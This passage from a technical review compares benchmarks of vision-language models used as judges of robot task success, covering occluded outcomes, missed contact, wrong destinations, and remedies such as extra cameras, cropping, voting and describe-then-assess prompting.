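The drawer and grapes examples can't establish a bias in either direction, although they look like opposite biases. The drawer attempt succeeded, so the judge could only err by missing the success, while the grapes attempt failed, so the judge could only err by reporting a success. Neither benchmark reports the comparison needed to measure bias, which is between the same judge's error rates on successful and failed attempts when the outcomes of both are hidden.

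Gemma wrote as if an attempt counted as a success unless something showed that it had failed, while Opus scored the drawer attempt as if it had achieved nothing unless the images showed otherwise. The available evidence may explain this difference. The first camera's view of the grapes is ambiguous but suggests a grasp, while the wrist camera's view of the drawer front shows nothing that looks like a placement. A judge that gives credit whenever it sees something resembling success, and only then, would make both errors. This seems the most plausible account of those two cases, but it doesn't explain the apple, since the frames plainly show an empty bowl. The judge misread visible evidence there, so the error is weak evidence about how judges treat hidden outcomes.

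The form of the query also affects the answer. On the 22 videos that show nothing of the task, the same models reported progress on most steps in pair queries and on hardly any in sequence queries. Unlike a pair query, a sequence query includes the whole sampled video and lets the model repeat a score. Either difference could be responsible, and Liang and colleagues did not test them separately. FailBench's question, like the pair query, has no neutral answer, and Andrade and colleagues found more approval with a binary verdict. Asking Gemma for a completion score on the FailBench recordings would show how much of its apparent optimism comes from having to choose.

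The wording of the prompt could have led Opus to give a low score. Liang and colleagues tell the general-purpose models to judge visible evidence and warn them that an execution may end without success. If Opus followed those instructions literally, it was right to withhold credit for a placement it could not see. PRIMO-R1 ran through its own interface and still dropped to 0.33, so the wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The wording also can't explain the difference between pair and sequence queries, because both used the same instructions.

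Comparing two moments also differs from judging the whole attempt. A model might answer "closer" for 15 pairs of images in a row and still answer "failure" when asked about the outcome, so the pair results on empty views are not evidence of a bias towards verdicts of success. The drawer comparison doesn't have this problem, since the final score and a FailBench verdict both concern the end of the attempt.

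Finally, the benchmarks tested different sets of models. RRM-Bench-1K did not include Gemma, and FailBench did not include Opus 5.5. Until someone tests the same models on matched successes and failures with the outcome hidden, developers can't assume that a blocked view will produce mainly one kind of error.

### Hidden objects whose position can be worked out

Some tests of VLMs hide objects but leave enough information to infer where they are or how many there are. These tests measure inference, which is useful to a judge only if the recording determines the answer.

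*CAPTURe* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) asked models to count objects in a regular pattern, such as rows of bread rolls, with a black box covering some of them. It told the models to assume that the pattern continued behind the box. For each image, the error is the difference between the model's count and the true count, divided by their sum. If there are 20 rolls and the model answers 16, the error is 4/36, or 11%.

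| | Real photographs, nothing covered | Real photographs, part covered | Generated images, nothing covered | Generated images, part covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 14.8% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Average of four VLMs | 21.1% | 27.4% | 9.3% | 14.2% |

On smaller samples of the covered images, people had an error of 3.8% on the photographs and 0.9% on the generated images, while GPT-4o had 14.1% and 8.4%. The models were therefore worse than people at continuing the pattern, but much of their error had nothing to do with the black box, because they also miscounted objects in full view. GPT-4o and the three other models date from 2024, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how current judges compare with people.

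Pothiraj and colleagues chose regular patterns because the hidden part would otherwise be impossible to infer. They point out that nobody could tell whether a covered patch in a random pile of coins contained coins or bare table. A judge of a robot's work has the same problem when a high rim hides the inside of a bowl. Seeing an apple in each of three bowls doesn't establish that the robot put one in the fourth, because an attempt can fail at any step. A model that is very good at completing patterns could even be more likely to wrongly assume the fourth apple is there.

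With video, a model can also work out where a hidden object is by remembering what happened before it disappeared. The shell game tests this ability, called object permanence. Someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups, swaps the cups around, and asks where the ball is. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 solves games with five swaps by writing down the ball's position as it goes, but is right in only 34% of games with 16 swaps. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, learned to solve the short games through fine-tuning but was right in only 37% of games with 16 swaps.

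Most robot tasks require the judge to remember less. On the front view of the drawer task, Opus gave a final score of 1.00 even though the closed drawer hid the bottle opener. It had images of the robot putting the opener inside and only one object to track. A robot that sorts identical parts into closed boxes and then moves the boxes would be harder to judge. Memory helps only if the judge received images of the decisive event, and the wrist view of the drawer task did not show the placement.

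### Whether models abstain when they can

Many tests check whether VLMs recognise questions that they can't answer from an image, but in most of them the question is unanswerable for a different reason than in robot judging. As *Dr. No* (2026) explains, UNK-VQA alters ordinary pairs of images and questions, for example by replacing a noun, and includes "Unanswerable" among the options. MM-UPD removes the correct option or pairs an image with a question that doesn't fit it. In both, a model can often succeed by noticing a mismatch. The apple and bowl example has no such mismatch. Both objects are in the picture and the question makes sense, but the image doesn't show the inside of the bowl.

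Two other papers give further reasons why high scores on such tests might not carry over. *VisionTrap* (2025) argues that many earlier tests made the missing information too obvious, for instance by visibly degrading the image. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) points out that models in earlier tests are told to decide whether a question is answerable, so the results don't show whether they would abstain without being prompted. That paper's own test, VAD-R, uses unedited photographs in which the evidence is missing. The developer of a robot judge can partly address the need for prompting, since "cannot tell" can easily be added to the allowed answers, but the model may still not choose it at the right times.

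*VB* (Tripathi, 2026) comes closer to the judge's problem by testing models on what is visible in a photo. Given a claim, such as that a laundry basket is visible, the model answers that it is visibly true or visibly false, or abstains. Tripathi photographed each scene before and after one small physical change, such as moving the object that blocks the view, to check whether the answer changed with the evidence. Of the nine models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall scores, 0.728 and 0.727 on a scale that combines several measures.

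These scores don't show that the models abstain when they should, because the correct answer to all 300 items in the main score is "true" or "false". The benchmark also contains items for which abstaining is correct, but Tripathi leaves them out of that score. One component of the main score also rewards guessing. A correct answer scores the model's stated confidence, a wrong answer scores 0, and an abstention scores 0.25. A model that has no idea and honestly states a confidence of 0.5 can expect 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as for abstaining. If it guesses and states a confidence of 1, it can expect 0.5.

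Still, a developer could first ask the model about visibility. "Is the inside of the bowl visible?" has a definite answer even when "Is the apple in the bowl?" does not, so the developer could accept a verdict about the apple only if the model answers yes to the first question. However, VB tests this skill on single photographs. In a recording of a robot, the model would have to decide whether any image shows the right place at the right moment.

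The "N/A" answer in *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to abstention among judges of robot tasks. *ProgressLM* gave 14 VLMs a demonstration of a task, as images or written steps, and a single image from an attempt. Each model had to estimate how far the task had progressed, or answer "N/A" if the image and the demonstration were inconsistent. *ProgressLM* created the inconsistent cases by altering only the image or only the demonstration. Most models still gave a percentage in these cases. ProgressLM-3B, a small model trained for this purpose, recognised the mismatches much more consistently.

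A model can recognise unanswerable cases simply by refusing often, so Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each model answered "N/A" when it should have given a percentage. InternVL-3.5-38B did so on 38% of the images that the benchmark labels answerable. Its rate was 0.5% for images from the camera that filmed the demonstration and 51.3% for images from a different camera. The corresponding figures were 0.1% and 11.7% for the version of ProgressLM-3B trained with reinforcement learning, and 0% and 1.8% for GPT-5. So at least the first two models seem to answer "N/A" partly because the camera angle differs from the demonstration's. A developer who took "N/A" to mean that the outcome was hidden would discard many usable recordings.

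The prompt also had a large effect. When Zhang and colleagues told InternVL-3.5-38B to find the closest step in the demonstration before estimating progress, its rate of wrongful refusals with a different camera fell from 51.3% to 0.9%, but its estimates became less accurate on average. The earlier refusals therefore can't have been a fixed judgement about which images were sufficient.

MM-UPD scores abstention in a way that would suit judges of robot tasks. It pairs each unanswerable question with an answerable version, and a model gets credit only if it answers one correctly and abstains on the other, so a model that always guesses or always abstains scores zero. The 347 paired videos in RRM-Bench-1K could support a similar test, in which a judge has to give the correct verdict from the sufficient view and answer "cannot tell" from the reduced one. People would first need to recheck some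 of the reduced views, because a partial view can still show that an attempt failed. If the camera shows the apple on the floor, for example, a judge can tell that it isn't in the bowl without seeing inside.

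## Outcomes that are in view but misread

A judge can also misjudge a task when the camera shows the outcome. In many of these errors, the robot makes the right movements but doesn't get the right result. Motion is what the arm and the objects visibly do, such as the arm carrying an apple across the table. The effect is the change in task state that the motion should produce, such as the apple ending up in the bowl named in the instruction.

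Motion is usually easier to judge than its effect, because motion covers a large part of the image and lasts for many frames. The effect can be tiny, such as a peg reaching the bottom of its hole, or it can disappear before the attempt ends. Even a large effect, such as an apple lying in one of two bowls, may count only if it matches the instruction.

Navasardyan and colleagues concluded that judges do well on FailBench when they can tell the outcome from which object moved, and perform close to chance when the outcome depends on physical contact. They did not label which attempts were of each kind, and their sources don't share a list of failure types that could be used to count them. The conclusion therefore rests on differences between sources and an informal inspection of errors.

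### Contact that was never made

The clearest difference is between two sources of real-robot recordings, REASSEMBLE and RoboFAC. On REASSEMBLE, the 13 judges had an average balanced accuracy of 0.52, and none scored above 0.60. On RoboFAC, the best judge reached 0.95.

For *REASSEMBLE*, Sliwowski, Jadav and colleagues (2025) recorded people steering a robot arm to insert and remove pegs, gears and electrical connectors on a standard assembly board. FailBench uses 124 short segments of these recordings, 64 of which show failures. The failures cover eight types, including failures to align, grasp, twist and push.

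Success and failure may differ by only a few dozen pixels. Suppose an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels spans one metre of table, so each pixel covers about 0.8 mm. A peg 8 mm thick is 10 pixels wide. If it stops 3 mm short of being seated, the difference is a strip about 4 pixels high, or 40 pixels out of more than 900,000. If the camera looks down at 60 degrees, the strip is half as high. The strip is also the same colour as the rest of the peg, so the judge has to know how far a seated peg should stick out. By comparison, an apple 7 cm across covers about 6,300 pixels in the same image, and its position shifts by hundreds of pixels when the robot carries it.

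Whether a gripper is holding an object can depend on an equally narrow gap between a finger and the object. From some angles, an object behind the fingers appears to be between them. But a gripped object usually rises with the arm, so a judge can infer the contact from the motion. A peg that stops short may give no such visible sign, especially if the clip ends there.

Sliwowski and colleagues describe a peg that stuck after insertion until the robot nudged it into place. The movement was clear in the output of an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel, but a still image taken before the nudge could easily be mistaken for a finished insertion. The arm's operator also felt the contact forces through the controller, which gave cues about whether a peg was aligned with its hole. If the outcome labels depend partly on what the operator felt, the images may not be enough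 to recover all of them.

Researchers who build robots for such tasks describe the same difficulty. In *ContactBench 1.0* (2026), policies that relied on cameras alone sometimes lined up a charger with a socket but stopped pushing too early, leaving it partly inserted. That benchmark tests policies, but a judge would have to recognise the same state. *Robust and Resilient Soft Robotic Object Insertion with Compliance-Enabled Contact Formation* (2025) uses a VLM to check insertions. Because the peg disappears from view as it goes in, the system gives the VLM a goal image and written success criteria, and separately checks the arm's final pose. *Contact Harness* (2026) adds force and touch sensing, on the grounds that occlusion and limited visual precision make cameras unreliable for assessing contact.

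The REASSEMBLE score fits this account, but the sources differ in other ways too.

| Source | Task | How the failures arose | Camera views | Attempts | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REASSEMBLE | Assembly and disassembly | Unstaged, while a person steered | 3 | 124 | 0.60 |
| RH20T | 15 kinds of manipulation | Unstaged, while a person steered | 2 | 300 | 0.71 |
| UR5-Fail | Picking, placing and pushing | Unstaged, during policy runs | 3 | 139 | 0.84 |
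| PhAIL | Moving items between bins | Unstaged, during policy runs | 2 | 80 | 0.89 |
| RoboFAC | Six real-robot tasks | Staged by a person | 1 | 60 | 0.95 |

The number of views doesn't explain the gap, because the judges had three on REASSEMBLE and only one on RoboFAC. Staging alone doesn't explain it either, since the best judge also did well on unstaged failures from policy runs. Of PhAIL's 67 failures, 61 are timeouts, and a judge could probably recognise many of these from items still in the first bin. However, the two lowest scores are for unstaged failures by human operators, which may be subtler than a policy's. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that REASSEMBLE is hard to judge because it requires knowledge of that particular board and because the parts are small and need precise handling.

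RoboFAC also shows that judges can recognise some failures of contact. Ten of its 30 failures are grasping errors. Gemma-4-31B-it scored 0.95 on 30 failures and 30 successes, which means three wrong judgements in total, so it must have caught at least seven of the ten grasping errors. A deliberate missed grasp may be easy to see because the object stays where it was.

The 0.60 figure is uncertain. With 124 attempts, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.51 to 0.69, and Gemma scored 0.608 when Navasardyan and colleagues reran it as a baseline for their cropping experiments. Some of the errors on REASSEMBLE may also have occurred because no camera captured the relevant evidence.

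The errors that Navasardyan and colleagues inspected only partly support the distinction between motion and contact. The judges mostly missed slipped grasps and jaws that closed on nothing. In one case, a judge accepted a bolt as inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and given it half a turn. But judges also accepted episodes in which a bowl lay upside down throughout or a knife blocked an opening. Those objects are easy to see, so their size in the image can't explain these errors. The judges seem to have credited the robot's movement without checking whether the scene allowed it to succeed.

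### Motion without its effect

RRM-Bench-1K tests this directly by labeling whether progress rises or falls at each step, a method it takes from *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026). That paper labels the direction of change because there is no consistent way to assign a completion percentage to attempts that go wrong and recover. It is easier to tell that dropping an object has moved the robot further from its goal.

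The task-state score can fall even when the robot has undone nothing. The program that compiles the score can grant temporary credit while the robot carries the apple, then withdraw it if the attempt fails. A judge that gave no credit for the carry would keep its score unchanged, and in a sequence query that would count as a miss.

In the Action–Effect suite, the robot may wipe a table with an empty gripper or press a switch that doesn't flip. In one recording, the robot makes a watering motion with a can but doesn't water the plant, and the can later tips over. Liang and colleagues plotted nine judges' scores for this recording. Claude Opus 5.5 and five others kept or raised their scores after the failed watering. Only GPT-6 Luna, SOLE-R1 and a Robo-Dopamine model lowered theirs.

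Only 15 of the benchmark's 1,702 falls follow an action that finished without producing its effect, so a judge's score on the suite probably depends mostly on other falls in the same executions.

A larger comparison uses Liang and colleagues' second reference score, which accumulates credit for completed actions. On 922 steps, this action score rose while the task-state score did not. In pair queries, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 answered "closer to the goal" on these steps 9 to 10 percentage points more often than on steps where both scores were flat. This difference is more informative than the raw rate because a pair query has no answer for "unchanged". These models had the best Macro-F1 in pair queries, but they still gave some credit for actions that had not improved the task state.

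Flora-Rewarder, VLAC-Cut and SOLE-R1 showed no such increase, but that isn't evidence that their judgments were based on the effect. They often reported rises throughout, including on 51% to 72% of the steps where the task state fell.

A flower-arranging attempt shows how a judge can lower its score at the right moment for the wrong reason. The robot failed three times before two flowers stayed in the vase, which left the task half complete. Opus apparently followed the carrying motion, raising its score each time the robot carried a flower and lowering it when the carry ended, whether or not the flower stayed. It was therefore correct to lower its score after the three failures, but its final score was near zero when the correct score was 0.5. Both Robo-Dopamine models lowered their scores after each failure and ended near the correct score. The scores from PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut kept rising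 through all three failures.

### An object in the wrong place

Large, clearly visible movements can also mislead a judge. Suppose a robot is told to put an apple in a red bowl, and there is a blue bowl beside it. If the robot drops the apple on the table, the images show that it isn't in any bowl. But if the robot puts the apple in the blue bowl, the images look almost exactly like a success, because the gripper still releases the apple into a bowl and moves away. To notice the error, the judge has to compare the destination with the instruction.

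Liang and colleagues measured how well judges recognise falls from each cause. They took the share of those falls that a judge reported and subtracted the share of all steps on which it reported a fall. This corrects for chance, since a judge that reports falls at random on 20% of steps will catch about 20% of the falls from any cause.

There were 704 falls after a drop or a failed release. On these steps, all seven general-purpose models, with both kinds of query, reported falls more often than their overall rate, by 0.10 to 0.36. Another 54 falls came after a placement at a wrong destination. On these, no model exceeded its overall rate by more than 0.04, which is at most about two more falls than random answers would catch.

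In sequence queries, the general-purpose models caught 0% to 6% of the wrong-destination falls. Some of these misses could come from judges that never credited the carry. But in pair queries, where the judges couldn't answer "unchanged", they still caught only 4% to 35%.

Some specialist judges did better. Robometer and VLAC-2B exceeded their overall rates by 0.19, and four others by 0.10 to 0.15, but none caught more than half of these falls. Specialists learn to reject wrong placements only if their training includes suitable failures. Liang and colleagues note that some training sets create failures by pairing a recording with a different instruction. This teaches a judge to notice when a recording shows a different task from the one in the instruction, whereas a wrong placement keeps the instruction and changes one relation in the scene.

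In one recording from the Semantic/Ordered Constraint suite, the robot releases a product into the wrong basket. Opus and GPT-6 Luna kept raising their scores, and Opus ended at full completion. Several specialist judges lowered their scores at the release and then raised them again. Of the nine judges plotted, only VLAC-Cut ended near zero. The footage came from a wrist camera, which may have made the baskets harder to tell apart.

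The table gives the F1 for falls on the three suites, with general-purpose models and Jev answering sequence queries.

| Judge | Action–Effect | Semantic/Ordered Constraint | Persistence/Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.352 | 0.114 | 0.438 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.333 | 0.112 | 0.419 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.194 | 0.031 | 0.386 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.253 | 0.159 | 0.318 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.274 | 0.185 | 0.317 |
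| VLAC-Cut | 0.232 | 0.229 | 0.335 |
| Robometer | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.262 |

The general-purpose models do much worse on the middle suite, while VLAC-Cut and Robometer do about as well there as on Action–Effect. Each execution can also contain drops and other failed attempts, so the suites don't isolate one type of error. F1 also tends to be higher where falls are more common, even for equally capable judges. The breakdown by cause is therefore better evidence than the suite scores that wrong destinations are especially hard.

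On the Semantic/Ordered Constraint suite, 19 of 26 judges had a lower Macro-F1 than a program that always answers "rising", more than on any other suite. But 21 scored below the program on a control group of clean successes, where almost every reported fall is an error. A judge can therefore score below the program by reporting too many falls, as well as by missing real ones.

### A condition achieved and then lost

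In the remaining case, the robot gets the right result and then undoes it, so the judge has to lower a score that was correct a moment earlier. In one attempt to put books back on a shelf, the robot completes part of the task and then, 19.6 seconds in, sweeps the shelf off the table, which drops the task-state score to zero. Five of nine judges lowered their scores to 0.05 or less. Flora-Rewarder's score stayed near 0.5, and the scores from PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut ended higher than before the shelf fell.

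Across RRM-Bench-1K, 66 falls follow the loss of an achieved condition. All seven general-purpose models, with both kinds of query, reported falls more often on these steps than they did overall, as did 15 of 18 single-view specialist judges. Robometer detected 55% of these falls, 40 percentage points above its overall rate. Robo-Dopamine-GRM-2.0-8B detected 68%, 35 points above its overall rate, while RoboReward detected none.

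These results are encouraging, but the 66 falls come from only seven executions. Several falling steps may belong to the same event, such as one shelf toppling, so the falls are not 66 independent tests. A judge that happened to handle four of the seven executions well could look reliable.

The losses in these executions may also be unusually obvious. A falling shelf is a large movement that looks like a setback, much like a dropped object. Nobody has shown that the same judges would detect a subtle loss, such as a plug working loose by a few millimetres. Detecting falls well in general doesn't guarantee detecting these losses either. VLAC-Cut had the highest F1 for falls among the single-view specialists but caught only 15% of the lost achievements.

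Some judges may continue to credit lost progress because they treat later images as more complete. Liang and colleagues examined 131 executions in which progress was lost at some point or the task ended incomplete. Seventeen of 27 judges gave scores that followed elapsed time more closely than actual progress on most of these executions. Robometer did so on 75% of them, despite its good results on lost achievements. GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 39%.

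### Wrong objects and wrong destinations

These results seem to conflict with Navasardyan and colleagues' observation that, in the errors they inspected, judges mostly caught a robot acting on the wrong object or on an item of the wrong colour. Catching those mistakes also requires comparing the scene with the instruction, which the general-purpose models on RRM-Bench-1K failed to do for wrong destinations.

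The two papers agree on wrong destinations, and much of their apparent conflict comes from how they group errors. Liang and colleagues put wrong objects and wrong destinations in the same suite, but their result for the 54 falls concerns only destinations. Navasardyan and colleagues classed wrong objects as semantic errors and objects released in the wrong place as physical errors, and found that judges mostly missed the physical errors.

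A judge may notice a wrong object more easily than a wrong destination because the object is visible for longer. If a carry lasts ten seconds and the judge receives one frame per second, the wrong object could appear in the gripper in ten frames. The wrong destination may become certain only at the release, when the gripper can also block part of the view. This explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it.

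The papers also test different abilities. A FailBench judge gives one verdict on the whole attempt, so it can miss the moment of the error and still answer "failure". These abilities can differ within one model. In sequence queries, GPT-6.1 Sol reported few of the wrong-destination falls, but it rarely gave a failed attempt in these suites a final score typical of a success. The inspection on FailBench also relied mostly on Gemma, which Liang and colleagues did not test.

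Some wrong-object failures may be easy for a judge to detect because of how researchers made them. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) built part of FailBench from successful robot recordings. One method kept the images and changed the instruction, for example by naming a different object. The judge then sees a clean, complete action on an object that the instruction doesn't mention, which may be more obvious than a real robot's mistake.

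The two findings therefore seem to concern mostly different errors, but neither paper shows that wrong objects are easier to catch. FailBench's recordings from Pacaud and colleagues could be used for a first check, since they include 25 failures labelled as a wrong object and 25 labelled as a wrong state or placement. Navasardyan and colleagues published a single score for both. Separate counts would show whether the same judge, giving the same kind of verdict, catches more of one than the other.

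## Giving the judge better evidence

A developer can often improve the verdicts without replacing the judge. The usual options are to add cameras, crop the images, combine several verdicts or ask a different question. A robot can also supply signals other than images. Only some of these options add information. A second camera may show the inside of the bowl, while a crop or a better question can only help the judge use what the recording already contains.

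### Adding cameras

RRM-Bench-1K includes 205 clips recorded by three synchronized cameras. Liang and colleagues gave general-purpose models all three views in one query and compared the results with those from each clip's main view alone. In pair queries, where the judge compares two neighbouring moments, GPT-6.1 Sol's Macro-F1 rose from 0.635 to 0.727 with all three views. GPT-5.6 Terra's rose by 0.042 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 0.022.

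Liang and colleagues tested whether three views help only because they give Sol three attempts at an answer. They took a majority vote over Sol's answers to the three views separately. Showing Sol all three views in one query beat the vote by 0.048, so Sol was combining information from the different views.

Sol gained 0.086 even on clips where each of the three views was sufficient, so hidden outcomes can't explain the whole gain. A second angle may make a visible scene easier to read, for instance by showing whether an apple is between the gripper's fingers or behind them. The main view was a wrist camera in 129 of the 205 clips, so a developer who already has a well-placed fixed camera might gain less.

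In sequence queries, where the judge scores all the sampled moments in order, a vote over separate views beat a joint query for all four general-purpose models in the comparison, although Sol gained 0.045 from the joint query. Jev 1.14 scored 0.584 on the main view, 0.581 with all three views together and 0.593 with a vote. The reason is unclear, but joint sequence queries are long. A video with 15 sampled moments becomes 45 images, and the model has to keep track of which ones belong together. Voting can also fail, because two views that miss the outcome can outvote the one that shows it.

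Some specialist judges also accept several views. For each video, Liang and colleagues put the view from its own camera in the main input slot and the other cameras' views of the same execution in the remaining slots.

| Judge | Macro-F1, one view | Macro-F1, several views |
|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B | 0.384 | 0.483 |
| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-2.0-4B | 0.483 | 0.569 |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.506 | 0.548 |
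| Flora-Rewarder | 0.541 | 0.524 |

On the videos with three cameras, the extra views raised the scores of the four Robo-Dopamine models by 0.072 to 0.101 and that of SOLE-R1 by 0.048. In the synchronized clips, all five models did better with a reduced main view plus the other cameras than with a sufficient view alone. The Robo-Dopamine gains are probably somewhat inflated, because these models are designed for three different images and the single-view test repeated one image in all three slots. The models also started from low scores. Even with the extra views, GRM-3B scores only slightly higher than a program that always answers "rising", which scores 0.474.

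Flora-Rewarder, which receives its views as tiles in a single frame, did not improve overall. Its score fell by 0.034 on videos whose main view was already sufficient and rose on the 28 videos with insufficient evidence. Tiling may leave too little detail in each view, but nobody tested that explanation. Robo-ValueRL, which always requires several views, scored only 0.416.

The order of the cameras also affects a judge's answers. Liang and colleagues reran 18 clips twice, once with identical input and once with a different camera in the main slot. For all seven judges in this test, the share of steps with the same answer was 10 to 49 percentage points lower with the camera swap than with identical input. A developer should fix the camera order before testing the judge and keep it afterwards.

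AnyviewMeter, an adaptation of the specialist judge Robometer, takes each camera's geometry as input along with its images. In principle, this lets the model relate the views to one another without relying on their order. The system would also need a new calibration whenever someone moves a camera. AnyviewMeter was not among the 27 judges on RRM-Bench-1K, so it has no comparable score.

Extra cameras roughly triple the number of images per query, and someone has to synchronize the cameras. If one lags by half a second, the apple may appear to the judge to be in the gripper and in the bowl at the same time.

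### Cropping to the decisive region

Cropping needs no new hardware. Navasardyan and colleagues tested a method on FailBench that uses two model calls. In the first, a localizer receives the instruction and four frames from across the attempt, and returns one rectangle around the region that should show whether the attempt succeeded. The localizer isn't given the outcome, so the rectangle can't reveal it. Software then crops footage from fixed cameras to that rectangle and leaves footage from moving cameras whole. In the second call, a detector judges the cropped recording with the same prompt and number of frames as it would use without cropping.

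With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. If cropping had no effect on accuracy, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.15% of the time (exact McNemar test, p = 0.0015).

| Source | Full frame | Cropped | Verdicts fixed | Verdicts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv (simulated) | 0.693 | 0.800 | 58 | 26 |
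| RoboArena (policy runs) | 0.740 | 0.810 | 12 | 5 |
| RH20T | 0.655 | 0.701 | 41 | 27 |
| REASSEMBLE | 0.567 | 0.591 | 12 | 9 |
| BDV2Fail (altered recordings) | 0.780 | 0.740 | 5 | 9 |
| PhAIL | 0.918 | 0.873 | 3 | 9 |
| All 13 sources with both outcomes | 0.773 | 0.797 | 223 | 160 |

Half of the net improvement comes from one simulated source, SimplerEnv. Without it, cropping corrected 165 wrong verdicts and made 134 correct ones wrong. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Leaving out the most favourable source is a harsh test, but the result suggests that a laboratory with real robots should expect a small gain, if any.

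The gain on the assembly tasks in REASSEMBLE is even less certain. Gemini scored 0.591 there with cropping, but 0.60 without cropping in the main FailBench test. The two uncropped runs therefore differed by more than the apparent gain from cropping.

Cropping can also remove evidence. PhAIL's scores and counts imply that its net loss consisted of six failed attempts newly judged successful. Most of PhAIL's failures are timeouts, where the robot was still moving items between bins when time ran out. Cropping to the second bin would hide the items left in the first. Whether that happened here is unknown, but the risk applies to any task whose success depends on several places at once.

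Other combinations of models show that both calls matter. As the detector, Gemma-4-31B-it improved from 0.768 to 0.787 with Gemini's rectangles, but only to 0.775 with its own. On UR5-Fail, using its own rectangles lowered its score from 0.842 to 0.727. Good rectangles don't always help, though. The ones that raised Gemini's score on SimplerEnv by 10.7 percentage points made no difference to Gemma's.

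Navasardyan and colleagues also tried blacking out everything outside the rectangle without resizing the frame. Gemma scored 0.784 this way, almost as high as with a crop, but only 0.774 when they enlarged the crop to fill the frame. This suggests that cropping works mainly by removing distractions. If the judge had needed more detail, enlarging the crop should have helped more than blacking out the surroundings.

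### Voting between models

The 13 judges on FailBench often make different mistakes. Navasardyan and colleagues measured how much two judges' mistakes overlap by dividing the number of attempts both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The average over all pairs was 0.28. That looks promising for a three-model vote, since two models could outvote a mistake by the third.

A majority vote of the three strongest models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best single model. On the assembly tasks, the vote scored 0.55, below the best single model's 0.60. Running three models costs about three times as much as running one.

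The vote gained so little because the strongest models share more mistakes than you would guess from the overlap figure. Gemini and Gemma are each wrong about a quarter of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong on about 6% of attempts, and the overlap would be about 0.14. Their actual overlap is 0.27, so they are both wrong on about 11%. Three independent judges with accuracies of 0.76, 0.74 and 0.69 would reach about 0.82 by majority vote.

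Some attempts seem hard for almost every model. Leaving aside the two specialists that nearly always answer "failure", the remaining 11 judges all got the same 59 attempts wrong, so no vote among them can correct those errors.

### Comparing two moments or scoring them all

Changing the question requires no extra models, and the effect can be larger. The table compares pair and sequence queries on RRM-Bench-1K.

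| Judge | Macro-F1, pair | Macro-F1, sequence | Fall precision / recall, pair | Fall precision / recall, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.632 | 0.553 | 0.326 / 0.355 | 0.736 / 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.621 | 0.564 | 0.287 / 0.384 | 0.688 / 0.196 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.603 | 0.624 | 0.264 / 0.331 | 0.697 / 0.237 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.558 | 0.387 | 0.200 / 0.212 | 0.679 / 0.129 |

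All seven general-purpose models except Opus had a higher Macro-F1 with pair queries than with sequence queries. But the comparison favours pair queries, because Macro-F1 treats an unchanged score as a miss and only sequence queries allow that answer. Pair queries increased recall but lowered precision. With them, Sol found roughly 600 of the 1,702 falls and raised about 1,250 false alarms, compared with about 415 falls and about 150 false alarms with sequence queries.

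Pair queries therefore suit a developer who wants to catch setbacks and can check the alarms, while sequence queries suit one who needs to trust each alarm. Sequence queries are also simpler to run, since a video with 15 sampled moments takes one request instead of 14.

Another prompting method, GVL, shuffles the images so that the model can't assume later ones show more progress, and then puts the scores back in order. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, GVL had a Macro-F1 of 0.528, below both pair and sequence queries. Shuffling also removes the order of events, which a judge may need to tell a placement from a removal.

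### Describing the video before assessing it

Judges also make mistakes because the instruction shapes what they expect to see. In an example from *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.3 a robot folding a shirt but told it that the robot was unfolding one. The model did not point out the mismatch. It wrote a program that gave a higher score whenever more pixels changed between frames, which rewards any movement.

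Their remedy, called Describe and Assess, withholds the instruction from the model call that describes the video. It works in four steps:

1. A model receives the video and the instruction and lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones. For "put the apple in the bowl", the list might be apple, bowl, cup and sponge.
2. In a separate call, a model receives sampled frames and the list, but not the instruction. It describes each frame, and the prompt forbids it to guess what the robot is trying to do.
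3. A final call receives the instruction and the written descriptions, but no images. The model first writes down what the scene would look like if the task were complete.
4. In the same call, it scores each frame from 0 to 100 against that description. Scores may go down, and the prompt tells the model not to substitute one object for another.

Without the object list, a model that doesn't know the task may leave out the object that matters or give it a name that the last call can't match to the instruction.

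Memmel and colleagues mostly measured how well the final scores rank attempts. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With no ties, a tau of 0.62 means 81% of pairs are in the right order. Tau doesn't measure whether any particular threshold separates successes from failures, so these figures are not comparable with balanced accuracy on FailBench. The table gives results on recordings held out from Robometer's training.

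| Model | One prompt, medium reasoning | Describe and Assess, medium reasoning | Describe and Assess, low reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.280 | 0.379 | 0.418 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.278 | 0.407 | 0.478 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.499 | 0.517 | 0.609 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 0.620 | 0.591 |

Every model improved, mostly without needing more reasoning. The gain is unstable, though. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, it was 0.018 at medium reasoning and 0.110 at low reasoning.

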